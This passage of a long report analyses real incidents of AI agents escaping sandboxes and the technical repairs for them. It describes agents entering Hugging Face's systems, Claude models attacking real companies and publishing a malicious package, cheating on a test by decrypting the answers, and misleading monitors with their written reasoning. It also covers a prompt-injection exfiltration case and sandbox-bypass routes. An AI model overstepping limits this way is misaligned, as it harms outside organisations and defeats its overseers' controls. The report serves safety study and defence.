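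METR classified about 60% of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When METR allowed more than one motive per agent, 97 of the 100 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts, which brings its account closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI's August summary covers both motives but describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

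METR's percentages are uncertain. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read and classify them. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did the reading, and METR warns that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that the text notes any removal important to the conclusions.

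In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents were trying to get a better result on a test, and neither account describes them as wanting to escape the sandbox for its own sake. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' goals, but the agents still entered Hugging Face's systems. They gained nothing from doing so, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to get past.

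METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so this investigation does not independently confirm OpenAI's figures on training or on the production setup.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It cut agents off from Artifactory and later removed the service from that research environment. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outgoing connections.

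The longer-term rules address the confused deputy problem directly. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed internet access, whether direct or "transitive", meaning through another service that has it. OpenAI is limiting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. Separate network controls at the sandbox and around the whole group of machines enforce these limits, and further controls are supposed to stop a compromised service from changing its own boundary. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

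One deputy remains because some work needs material from the web. It is a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, which high-risk workloads may use for specific purposes. Other research may get live pages through it case by case. OpenAI will have to monitor this service as closely as it should have monitored Artifactory. On 26 May, agents misused a web cache that OpenAI had provided for controlled access to web content. They used it to write to Hugging Face and to set up a relay there that could fetch other pages for them.

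Other changes assume that some barrier will fail. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. A severe alert calls staff at any hour, and they should pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents described their actions in plain words, but OpenAI had tuned the monitors after studying this incident.

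OpenAI is also using its own models to test whether the new boundaries hold. It is changing its training to reward a model for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping. That would address the spreadsheet case more directly than any network rule, because the agent there had no honest way to finish the task and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, no reward for saying so. OpenAI paused this kind of training for its latest models intended for release while it made the changes, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

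## Other reports of models crossing limits without being told to

The agents in the Hugging Face incident found new flaws in the software that was meant to contain them. In most other public reports of models crossing limits on their own, somebody had left a way past the limits, so the model didn't need a flaw in its sandbox.

In an early case from 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on hacking exercises. According to the company's system card, the machine o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. While looking for the fault, o1 found a Docker control service that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag. Nobody had told o1 to go outside its container, though the exercise was about breaking into things. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had gathered extra access when its goal proved impossible.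 Several of the 2026 cases also began with a task the model could not finish as intended.

### Four attacks through an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR in August.

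All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag, and was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models had no sandbox to defeat.

| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | Why it stopped |
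|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Took administrator control of a third party's machine and read one person's private details | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one; in the worst run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
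| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public store of Python software | Published a malicious package there, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one firm's leaked credentials | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring machines and got into one company's systems | It recognised a real company |

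These cases don't fit neatly into the three grades of "unprompted". Nobody told the models to escape, but the prompt did mention the boundary. It contained a false statement that there was no connection, rather than a rule against using one, and it set no limits on where to look for the flag. A model that then finds a working connection has some reason to suspect a simulation.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) presented these incidents alongside OpenAI's as cases of models reaching real systems during safety tests. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude used an open path and then exploited simple weaknesses, such as poor passwords, in the systems it found. This difference is important for judging sandboxes, though it matters little to the organisations attacked.

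In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It was partly reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three studied, stopped after recognising a real company. Anthropic revised that view on 9 September. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each later stretch of ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

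In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Because the connection was permitted, the model exceeded its assignment without crossing a technical barrier.

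### What 481 million transcripts show about frequency

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. After discovering that it had missed some runs with internet access, the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The second search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

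Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which an attack on an outside system was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become 3,000 times safer.

Let O mean that a run offers an opening, and C that the model goes through it without permission. If C can happen only when O does, then

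P(C) = P(O) × P(C | O)

The searches give a rough lower estimate of P(C) for severe incidents. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent that has a usable opening needs P(C | O), which the searches can't supply because nobody knows how many runs had both an opening and a reason to use it. In the AI Security Institute's test, which always had an open connection, the model crossed the limit in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%, and the result applies only to one model doing a hacking exercise with reduced safeguards.

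The search could also have missed cases. It began with signs of internet access, so it might have missed an agent that broke a rule entirely within its own machine. The second stage relied on Claude's judgement, and the September assessment shows that a model can mislead a monitor without trying to. One of Anthropic's other monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The large search found this incident, but it might have missed a less dramatic one with equally persuasive reasoning.

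Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a check for sandbox escapes in recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Where the company had used its own sandbox tooling, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find models using various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of an outside system. This is the best public evidence that models seldom break a working sandbox unless asked to, though it covers one company's models and depends on its monitors. However, Anthropic had earlier said that its models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

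*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a milder behaviour, attempts to get round restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a completion means one response from the model, a long task may contain a thousand of them. At a rate of 0.01%, and if responses are independent, such a task would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one attempt. The true chance could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and attempts probably cluster in a few difficult tasks.

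METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its scope and tried to hide what it had done. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one.

The catalogue gives examples of what happens but does not show how often. METR chose 18 cases from its own tests because they looked interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and only three from an OpenAI post, probably because of how much each company had published in a usable form. METR also cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

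### Restrictions that got in the way of ordinary work

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is a better guide to everyday use than the hacking exercises. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have done so;
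- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum that summarizes the report, says the detailed examples arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. None of these tasks involved attacking computers, so the examples are closer than the July incidents to the grade in which the task doesn't mention the boundary.

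The four groups also differ in how the model crossed its limits. The first involved a software flaw, though in a server and not necessarily in the agent's sandbox. The wrongly submitted form required no flaw, since websites accept forms from anyone. The link-shortening cases most resemble the bugs in coding agents. A short web address works much like a symbolic link, so a tool that checks only the address it receives can fetch something else.

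Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. But the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

A demonstration by Ona (2026) belongs mainly to the middle grade, because Claude Code reached a forbidden program under another name after the user had told it to find a way. When the sandbox stopped the program, the agent proposed, without being told to, running it outside the sandbox, and asked for approval first. Ona, which sells a competing control, left the user's instruction out of its summary and wrote that the agent "just wanted to finish the task".

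Sometimes the limit protects a test rather than a computer. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a test, broke the encryption on the answers and used them. Nobody had told it to cheat. The incident is evidence about whether models follow the rules of a test, not about whether they escape sandboxes.

### Tests with no permitted solution

To measure these tendencies, Anthropic built simulated tasks that a model could not complete within its limits. One set covered ordinary software engineering, data and infrastructure work, where Anthropic counted concrete attempts to cross the sandbox boundary. Another set recreated the hacking exercises, where it counted severely harmful actions, such as breaking into a third party's system or publishing a malicious package. A separate model simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

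| Claude model | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary | Hacking runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but by Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. Mythos 5 stands out only in the hacking exercises.

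Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in ordinary coding work, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. A model's behaviour in one setting is evidently a weak guide to its behaviour in the other, and a single score for "respects restrictions" would hide the difference.

These percentages are not estimates for normal use, where most tasks have an honest solution and nobody is trying to provoke the model. In the hacking runs, whenever a model did severe harm, its reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so these runs can't easily show what a model would do to a real company.

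### Persistence, reward or misunderstanding

Anthropic attributes the July incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Both terms describe the models' behavior more than they explain it.

A model may cross a limit because it doesn't understand what a restriction means, which fits Opus 4.7 fairly well. When researchers interrupted its attack with questions, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the system. In reruns, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed that rate, but a notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

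Opus 4.7 seems to have mistakenly believed it had permission. It can't have held that belief very firmly, because every time the researchers asked who had granted the permission, it conceded that it had none.

Misunderstanding is a much weaker excuse for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence outside the task, but during the incident it clearly treated only about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet.

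The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. With stronger evidence that the system was real, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took the next step outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, roughly the same rate as before. Only explicitly telling it that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. The AI Security Institute's October follow-up to its own incident similarly found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

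Persistence explains these results better. In another experiment, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. The model understood the rule well enough to obey it, but its own recent work soon had more influence on what it did. Something similar may have happened with the coding agents that identified a link and wrote through it anyway.

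Two of the models attacked outsiders after they had run out of permitted things to do and had no working way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. The internal research model never had that option. When researchers gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it accepted every time within four turns of finding its target gone, but only 40% of the time within ten turns of the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real. A model trying to get out for its own reasons would have had no use for the offer.

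Training is a likely source of this persistence. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so if some training tasks can be solved only by cheating, the model may learn to break rules to get the reward. Anthropic tested this by training an Opus model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the resulting model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

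The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents. Some of Anthropic's other data are evidence against that explanation. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes with mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end, and one would not expect that decline if training had been rewarding such reasoning. In the training run that contributed to OpenAI's internal research model, however, probing outside the task became more common over time.

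Anthropic's decision to leave some early exercises out of training may have mattered as much. In these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. It released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

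This evidence favours the explanation that the models were persistent because training either encouraged persistence or failed to restrain it. A general desire for reward fits less well, since the internal research model readily gave up once it could do so without penalty. However, a model that cared only about its score might also do this when the task looked hopeless, so it is hard to distinguish the two explanations from behaviour alone.

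Misunderstanding probably matters more in the milder October cases. A limit in a page-fetching tool comes with no explanation, so a model could mistake it for a technical fault of the kind programmers routinely work around. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation when a model bypasses a demand for payment.

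## Repairs, and what each one leaves open

A model may cross a limit because it is persistent, because it misunderstands its task or because someone has misled it. Better training can make all of these less common, but the sandbox still has to enforce its limits when training fails. Most of the flaws behind these cases have general repairs, some of them decades old. Each repair removes a particular kind of flaw but reduces compatibility or convenience, which is often why a product lacks it.

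### Open the file once

When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle, a number that refers to the open file itself instead of its name. If somebody then renames the file or puts a link in its place, the handle still refers to the original. An agent's file tool can use handles to close the gap between checking and acting:

1. It opens the workspace folder when the session starts and keeps the handle.
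2. It opens each requested file relative to that handle, and has the kernel refuse any path that leaves the folder.
3. It finds the real location of the open file and compares that location with the user's rules.
4. If the rules call for approval, it shows the user the real location and keeps the file open while they decide.
5. It reads or writes through the same handle, without looking up the name again.

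Linux 5.6 added a system call, openat2, that does the second step in one operation. According to its manual page, *openat2(2)*, it exists mainly to let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths. The kernel applies the restrictions to every part of the path, including the parts behind a link. An older option for refusing links covered only the last part of a path, a loophole the Janus team had run into.

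| Option | What the kernel does | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Refuses a path that leaves the folder at any point | Links to shared files elsewhere |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | Treats the folder as the top of the file system | Links whose targets now resolve to a different place |
| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Refuses every symbolic link | Any setup that relies on links |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | Refuses special links to what running programs have open, which can lead out of a container | Programs that reopen files through such links |
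| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Refuses to cross into another mounted file system | Folders attached from elsewhere |

RESOLVE_BENEATH suits a workspace best. The kernel checks that the path stays inside the folder while following it, so the program doesn't need to compare path strings and an attacker can't swap a file between the check and the use. If someone moves folders during the lookup and the kernel can't rule out an escape, the call fails and the program can retry. RESOLVE_BENEATH would have prevented the prefix and link flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server and the race that Snyk found in OpenClaw.

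Even a check inside the kernel can be wrong. FreeBSD had an earlier option for the same purpose, but a bug made it "effectively insecure", and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one based on the Linux version.

The main drawback is poor portability, since openat2 works only on Linux, and the usual C library there has no ready-made function for it. Refusing all links also causes trouble for ordinary users, because a system update can put a link into a path that had none. The manual recommends letting users turn that option off unless it serves a specific security purpose. openat2 also only opens files, so to delete or rename one safely, a program has to hold the enclosing folder open and act on the file's name within that folder.

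A program may also need to examine a file before it gets permission to read or change it. Linux can issue a handle that identifies a file without giving access to its contents. LWN, a Linux news site, described a proposal that would let a program reopen such a handle with more rights, without looking up the file's name again.

File handles would not have prevented the problem with Cursor's Python extension. The agent changed a program file that it was allowed to change, using the file's real name, and the extension then ran it.

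### Pass the permission along with the request

Hardy's compiler needed something else, because it opened exactly the file the customer had named. Let C be the set of files the customer could write, and D the set the compiler could write under its own licence. Tymshare's system allowed the compiler to write to a file f whenever

f ∈ C ∪ D

The billing file was in D but not in C, and for debugging output the right condition was f ∈ C.

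With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a reference to the output file that carries permission to write to it, instead of a file name. The compiler holds a separate capability for its statistics file. It writes debugging output with the customer's capability and statistics with its own, so it never has to determine whose authority applies. The customer can't pass along a capability for the billing file without having one, and knowing the file's name doesn't provide one.

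Capsicum brought this idea to FreeBSD. Robert Watson, who had defeated the system call wrappers, was one of its designers. A program starts normally, opens what it needs, and then enters a "capability mode" that it cannot leave. From then on it can't open anything by a global name, and can use only the handles it holds and the files beneath folders it has handles for, though another program can pass it more handles. Each handle can have its own limits, such as read-only access. According to developers' notes on the Linux kernel's *namei* code, the idea for RESOLVE_BENEATH goes back to Capsicum.

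Under this design, the Claude Code application in CVE-2026-39861 would have written to the workspace through a handle limited to that folder. It could not have followed the sandboxed command's link out of the folder, because it would not have been using the user's full rights.

This repair requires someone to reorganise the program. If the program needs another library halfway through a job, it can't open the library by name, so the designer must supply it in advance or provide a helper that passes it to the program. That is manageable for an agent's own file tools and helpers, but much harder for the compilers, package managers and scripts that a coding agent starts, because nearly all of them are written to open files by name.

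Researchers are trying to bring similar controls to agents. Rashidi's survey describes AgentBound, which gives MCP servers permissions like those of Android apps. It derives these permissions from each server's source code, so users don't have to write the rules, but a server's code may be able to do more than a particular user wants.

Passing permission along with the request does not protect the user when the permission belongs to the attacker. Anthropic describes such a case in Cowork, whose network filter had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a workspace file supplied a key to an attacker's account at that service, and Claude followed them and uploaded the user's files to the account. The key was valid and the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that user's virtual machine.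 It now thinks of approving a destination as granting every function available there, which had been the effect all along.

### Put the limits in the kernel

A permission layer that reads commands as text has to anticipate every way of writing a command. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a project that collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and used a language model to look for ways around them. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed.

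Limits in the kernel avoid this. The product sets them before it starts a command, and they apply to whatever the command and its child processes do, however the command is written. macOS provides these limits through Seatbelt. On Linux, a program can use Landlock to permanently give up access to parts of the file system, for itself and its children. Linux also has namespaces, which give a process its own view of files, networks and other processes, so the process has no usable name for much of what lies outside that view. Claude Code's Linux sandbox uses Bubblewrap, which builds the sandbox from namespaces.

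These limits do not apply to the file tools and helpers that run outside the sandbox, unless a developer sandboxes them too. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains how to start an MCP server inside the company's open-source sandbox runtime. A server that must communicate with a local database or another program will then need an exception.

Exceptions are the main cost of this repair, and Anthropic documents several for Claude Code:

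- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing its commands among those that run outside.
- When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may propose to run it again without the sandbox, though the user has to approve. An administrator can turn this off.
- Sandboxed commands can by default read nearly the whole computer, because many development tools expect to.
- The network filter relies on the host name that a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that are not on the approved list.

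Each exception has a sensible reason, but running Docker outside the sandbox again lets a powerful program act on the agent's requests. Users who want the protection have to check the exceptions as well as whether the sandbox is on.

Kernel enforcement also depends on choosing the right boundary. In the Codex CLI flaw, the working folder proposed by the model could become the writable area, so even the most reliable enforcement would have applied the wrong boundary.

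### Refuse when the check cannot be completed

A check can allow an action, forbid it, or be inconclusive. The filesystem server's error handler treated a forbidden link as a missing file, and Cursor treated a failed lookup as permission to use the original path. The repair is to keep the three results separate and to refuse the action, or at least ask the user, whenever the check is inconclusive.

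openat2 makes this easier for programmers. It returns one error when a path leaves the permitted folder and a different one when the kernel can't be sure. It also rejects options it doesn't recognise, whereas the older call ignores some of them. A program that requests a protection the kernel lacks therefore gets an error instead of an unprotected file.

The same decision comes up when the whole sandbox is unavailable. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap isn't installed on a Linux machine, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. A setting makes it stop instead, which Anthropic intends for organisations that require the sandbox. The default is convenient for someone trying Claude Code on an unusual machine. But a user who overlooks the warning may approve commands thinking the sandbox will contain them, and anyone who leaves an agent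 unattended should turn this setting on.

Failing closed can make a product seem broken, which is why Anthropic moved Cowork's main loop out of its virtual machine. A team that wants to fail closed also has to make failures rare, or users will demand a way around the refusals.

Some of the worst checks in these cases ran without error. Claude Code compared a link's name with the deny rules and found no match. Cursor had an accurate record that the user had approved an MCP server, but the server's command had since changed.

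### Treat the agent's files as untrusted

Pillar Security's cases need a repair outside the agent. Developers have to identify the programs that read the workspace and the files that can start code or change a program's settings. They can then run those programs in the agent's sandbox, make them wait for the user's approval, or move the files somewhere the agent can't write.

Researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user to answer the trust prompt before it reads the project's settings. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine as suspiciously as they would a request from the internet.

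Agents increasingly keep notes, instructions and unfinished work from one session to the next, and Anthropic warns that a hostile instruction saved in these files will load again each time the agent starts. Checking the files for hostile text at startup would help, but the model or filter doing the check would miss some of it.

Developers would lose some convenience, because many of these programs are useful for acting without being asked. An editor that waits for permission before it inspects a Python environment is more annoying to use, and an agent that can't change the environment can't install packages. Developers also can't easily be sure that the list of dangerous files is complete, as Cursor found when its rules missed Git metadata stored under another name. Running the program that reads the files inside the sandbox avoids the need for a list, if the program can work there.

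None of this would have helped with the prefix flaw in the filesystem server, because the agent could read the neighbouring folder without waiting for another program to act on anything it had written.

### Give the agent its own machine

One kernel flaw can be enough to escape from a container. A virtual machine's kernel runs above a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. The usual reason for preferring virtual machines, given in MITRE's *MID 015*, is that a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor.

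Official British advice has long leaned this way. *Cloud Security Guidance Separation*, an older government paper, describes hypervisors as the typical way to keep cloud customers' computing apart, with separate physical hardware as an occasional alternative. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a scale for isolating an agent's computing, from no separation from other work to dedicated hardware. A second, four-level scale runs from unrestricted network access to no external access and a model hosted on site.

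The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls themselves, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, written for the software company Red Hat, Geiger (2026) similarly argues that no single sandbox technology covers the whole threat. The UK AI Security Institute applies the same reasoning in its toolkit, which offers containers for ordinary evaluations and virtual machines for high-risk ones.

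There is little public data on how well these stronger sandboxes contain agents. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a trial in which a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6, told to escape, got out of an ordinary virtual machine but not one run by Firecracker, which offers far fewer features to attack. This was one researcher's experiment on one computer, with no success rates, and Trail of Bits accepts that the model might have escaped from Firecracker with more time. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) relays the finding and concludes "It won't work", which is too sweeping because Firecracker also runs virtual machines. The result suggests that a sandbox's security depends more on how much it exposes to attack than on whether it is a virtual machine.

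Other measurements concern the overhead of isolation more than its strength. Rashidi's survey includes IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party components apart and adds less than 30% overhead to most test queries. It also includes DeltaBox, which can return an agent's environment to an earlier state in a few milliseconds by saving only what has changed. But Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems with permission systems on the same test, so a buyer has little basis for choosing between them.

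Cowork's virtual machine has some practical drawbacks. It takes longer to start than a process sandbox, and a company's security software can't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring. Of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms, two operate from outside it and would still work if the agent gained administrator rights inside.

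A virtual machine does nothing about a shared service that will act for the agent. Let R be the set of places the agent may reach, and S the set that a service will reach at the agent's request. The agent's real limit is R ∪ S, so the service adds nothing to the agent's reach only if

S ⊆ R

Artifactory broke this condition because it could reach the internet and the agents were not supposed to. OpenAI's later ban on "transitive" internet access follows the same condition, and Docker has applied it to its own product. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each sandbox is a small virtual machine with a private copy of the Docker service, so an agent that takes control of that copy shouldn't gain control of the one on the user's computer.

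Taken literally, the rule means that a package service can't fetch a new package for an agent with no internet access, because the service can reach no further than the agent. The NCSC's most robust arrangement for high-risk work is a disconnected environment with the tools and information already downloaded, so someone has to predict what the agent will need. Most companies will probably settle for a service that can reach a few destinations, so how it handles the agent's requests becomes part of the sandbox.

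A virtual machine usually shares the workspace with the host so that the user can get the results. If an editor on the host opens the same folder, it may still run a hook that the agent wrote there. Moving the agent to a virtual machine would therefore not have fixed the problem Pillar found with Cursor's hooks unless the editor moved too.

### Better prompts or firmer boundaries

Security researchers and vendors disagree about how much effort to put into the approval prompt. Wiz and Adversa AI focus on its accuracy, since a user can't make a sensible decision if the prompt names the wrong file. Anthropic has put more of its engineering into limiting what an agent can do, partly because users pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them.

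The NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate both caution against relying on prompts alone. The NCSC means the instructions given to a model, and the Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), appears to mean the same when it mentions prompts alongside a model's built-in safeguards, so these cautions probably don't support Anthropic's side. On human approval, the NCSC recommends keeping people involved in higher-risk work and also having the software enforce limits.

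The case for boundaries is strongest when the user lacks the knowledge to judge a request. Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine partly because an office worker can't be expected to interpret a shell command. Developers can, but their habits change with experience. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code approve its own actions about twice as often as new users did, and also interrupted it more often. They had stopped checking each step and were watching for signs that the agent had gone off course. That is a reasonable way to supervise one agent, but it gets harder as the agent writes longer commands or the user runs several agents at once.

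Security boundaries can also have bugs. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in 2026, the organisers accepted attacks on coding agents only if they crossed a security boundary during ordinary use, and excluded attacks that only used prompts to change what a model did. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, some of which the vendors already knew about.

Enforcing a boundary also doesn't ensure that an agent does what the user wanted. An agent with permission to change the workspace can delete the wrong file there without breaking any rule. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and none of the access-control papers in the survey addresses this problem. Nearly all such access-control systems also rely on their rules being correct. One of them, the Open Agent Passport, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to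 zero under a strict policy, but that result doesn't show how much legitimate work the policy blocked or whether a typical user would write one as strict.

The two approaches work well together. If the kernel enforces the ordinary limits, the product needs to ask for approval only when the agent tries to exceed them, so users see fewer prompts. NVIDIA's advice for coding agents recommends a separate kernel for the sandbox and a fresh approval every time an action would break the isolation, and it rejects approving once and running many times. Fresh approvals are practical only if such actions are rare. A developer whose agent needs a new network connection every few minutes will soon approve them as carelessly as before, and would be better served by a longer list of permitted destinations.

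YoloFS, another system in Rashidi's survey, is designed to avoid the choice between constant approval and unrestricted access. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots, so the user can review the effects and undo mistakes. Staging can keep a change away from other programs until someone accepts it, whereas the Reject button in Windsurf appeared after the attacker's key was already in place. This works for files, but it can't recall data the agent has already sent across the network, so somebody still has to decide in advance where the agent may connect.
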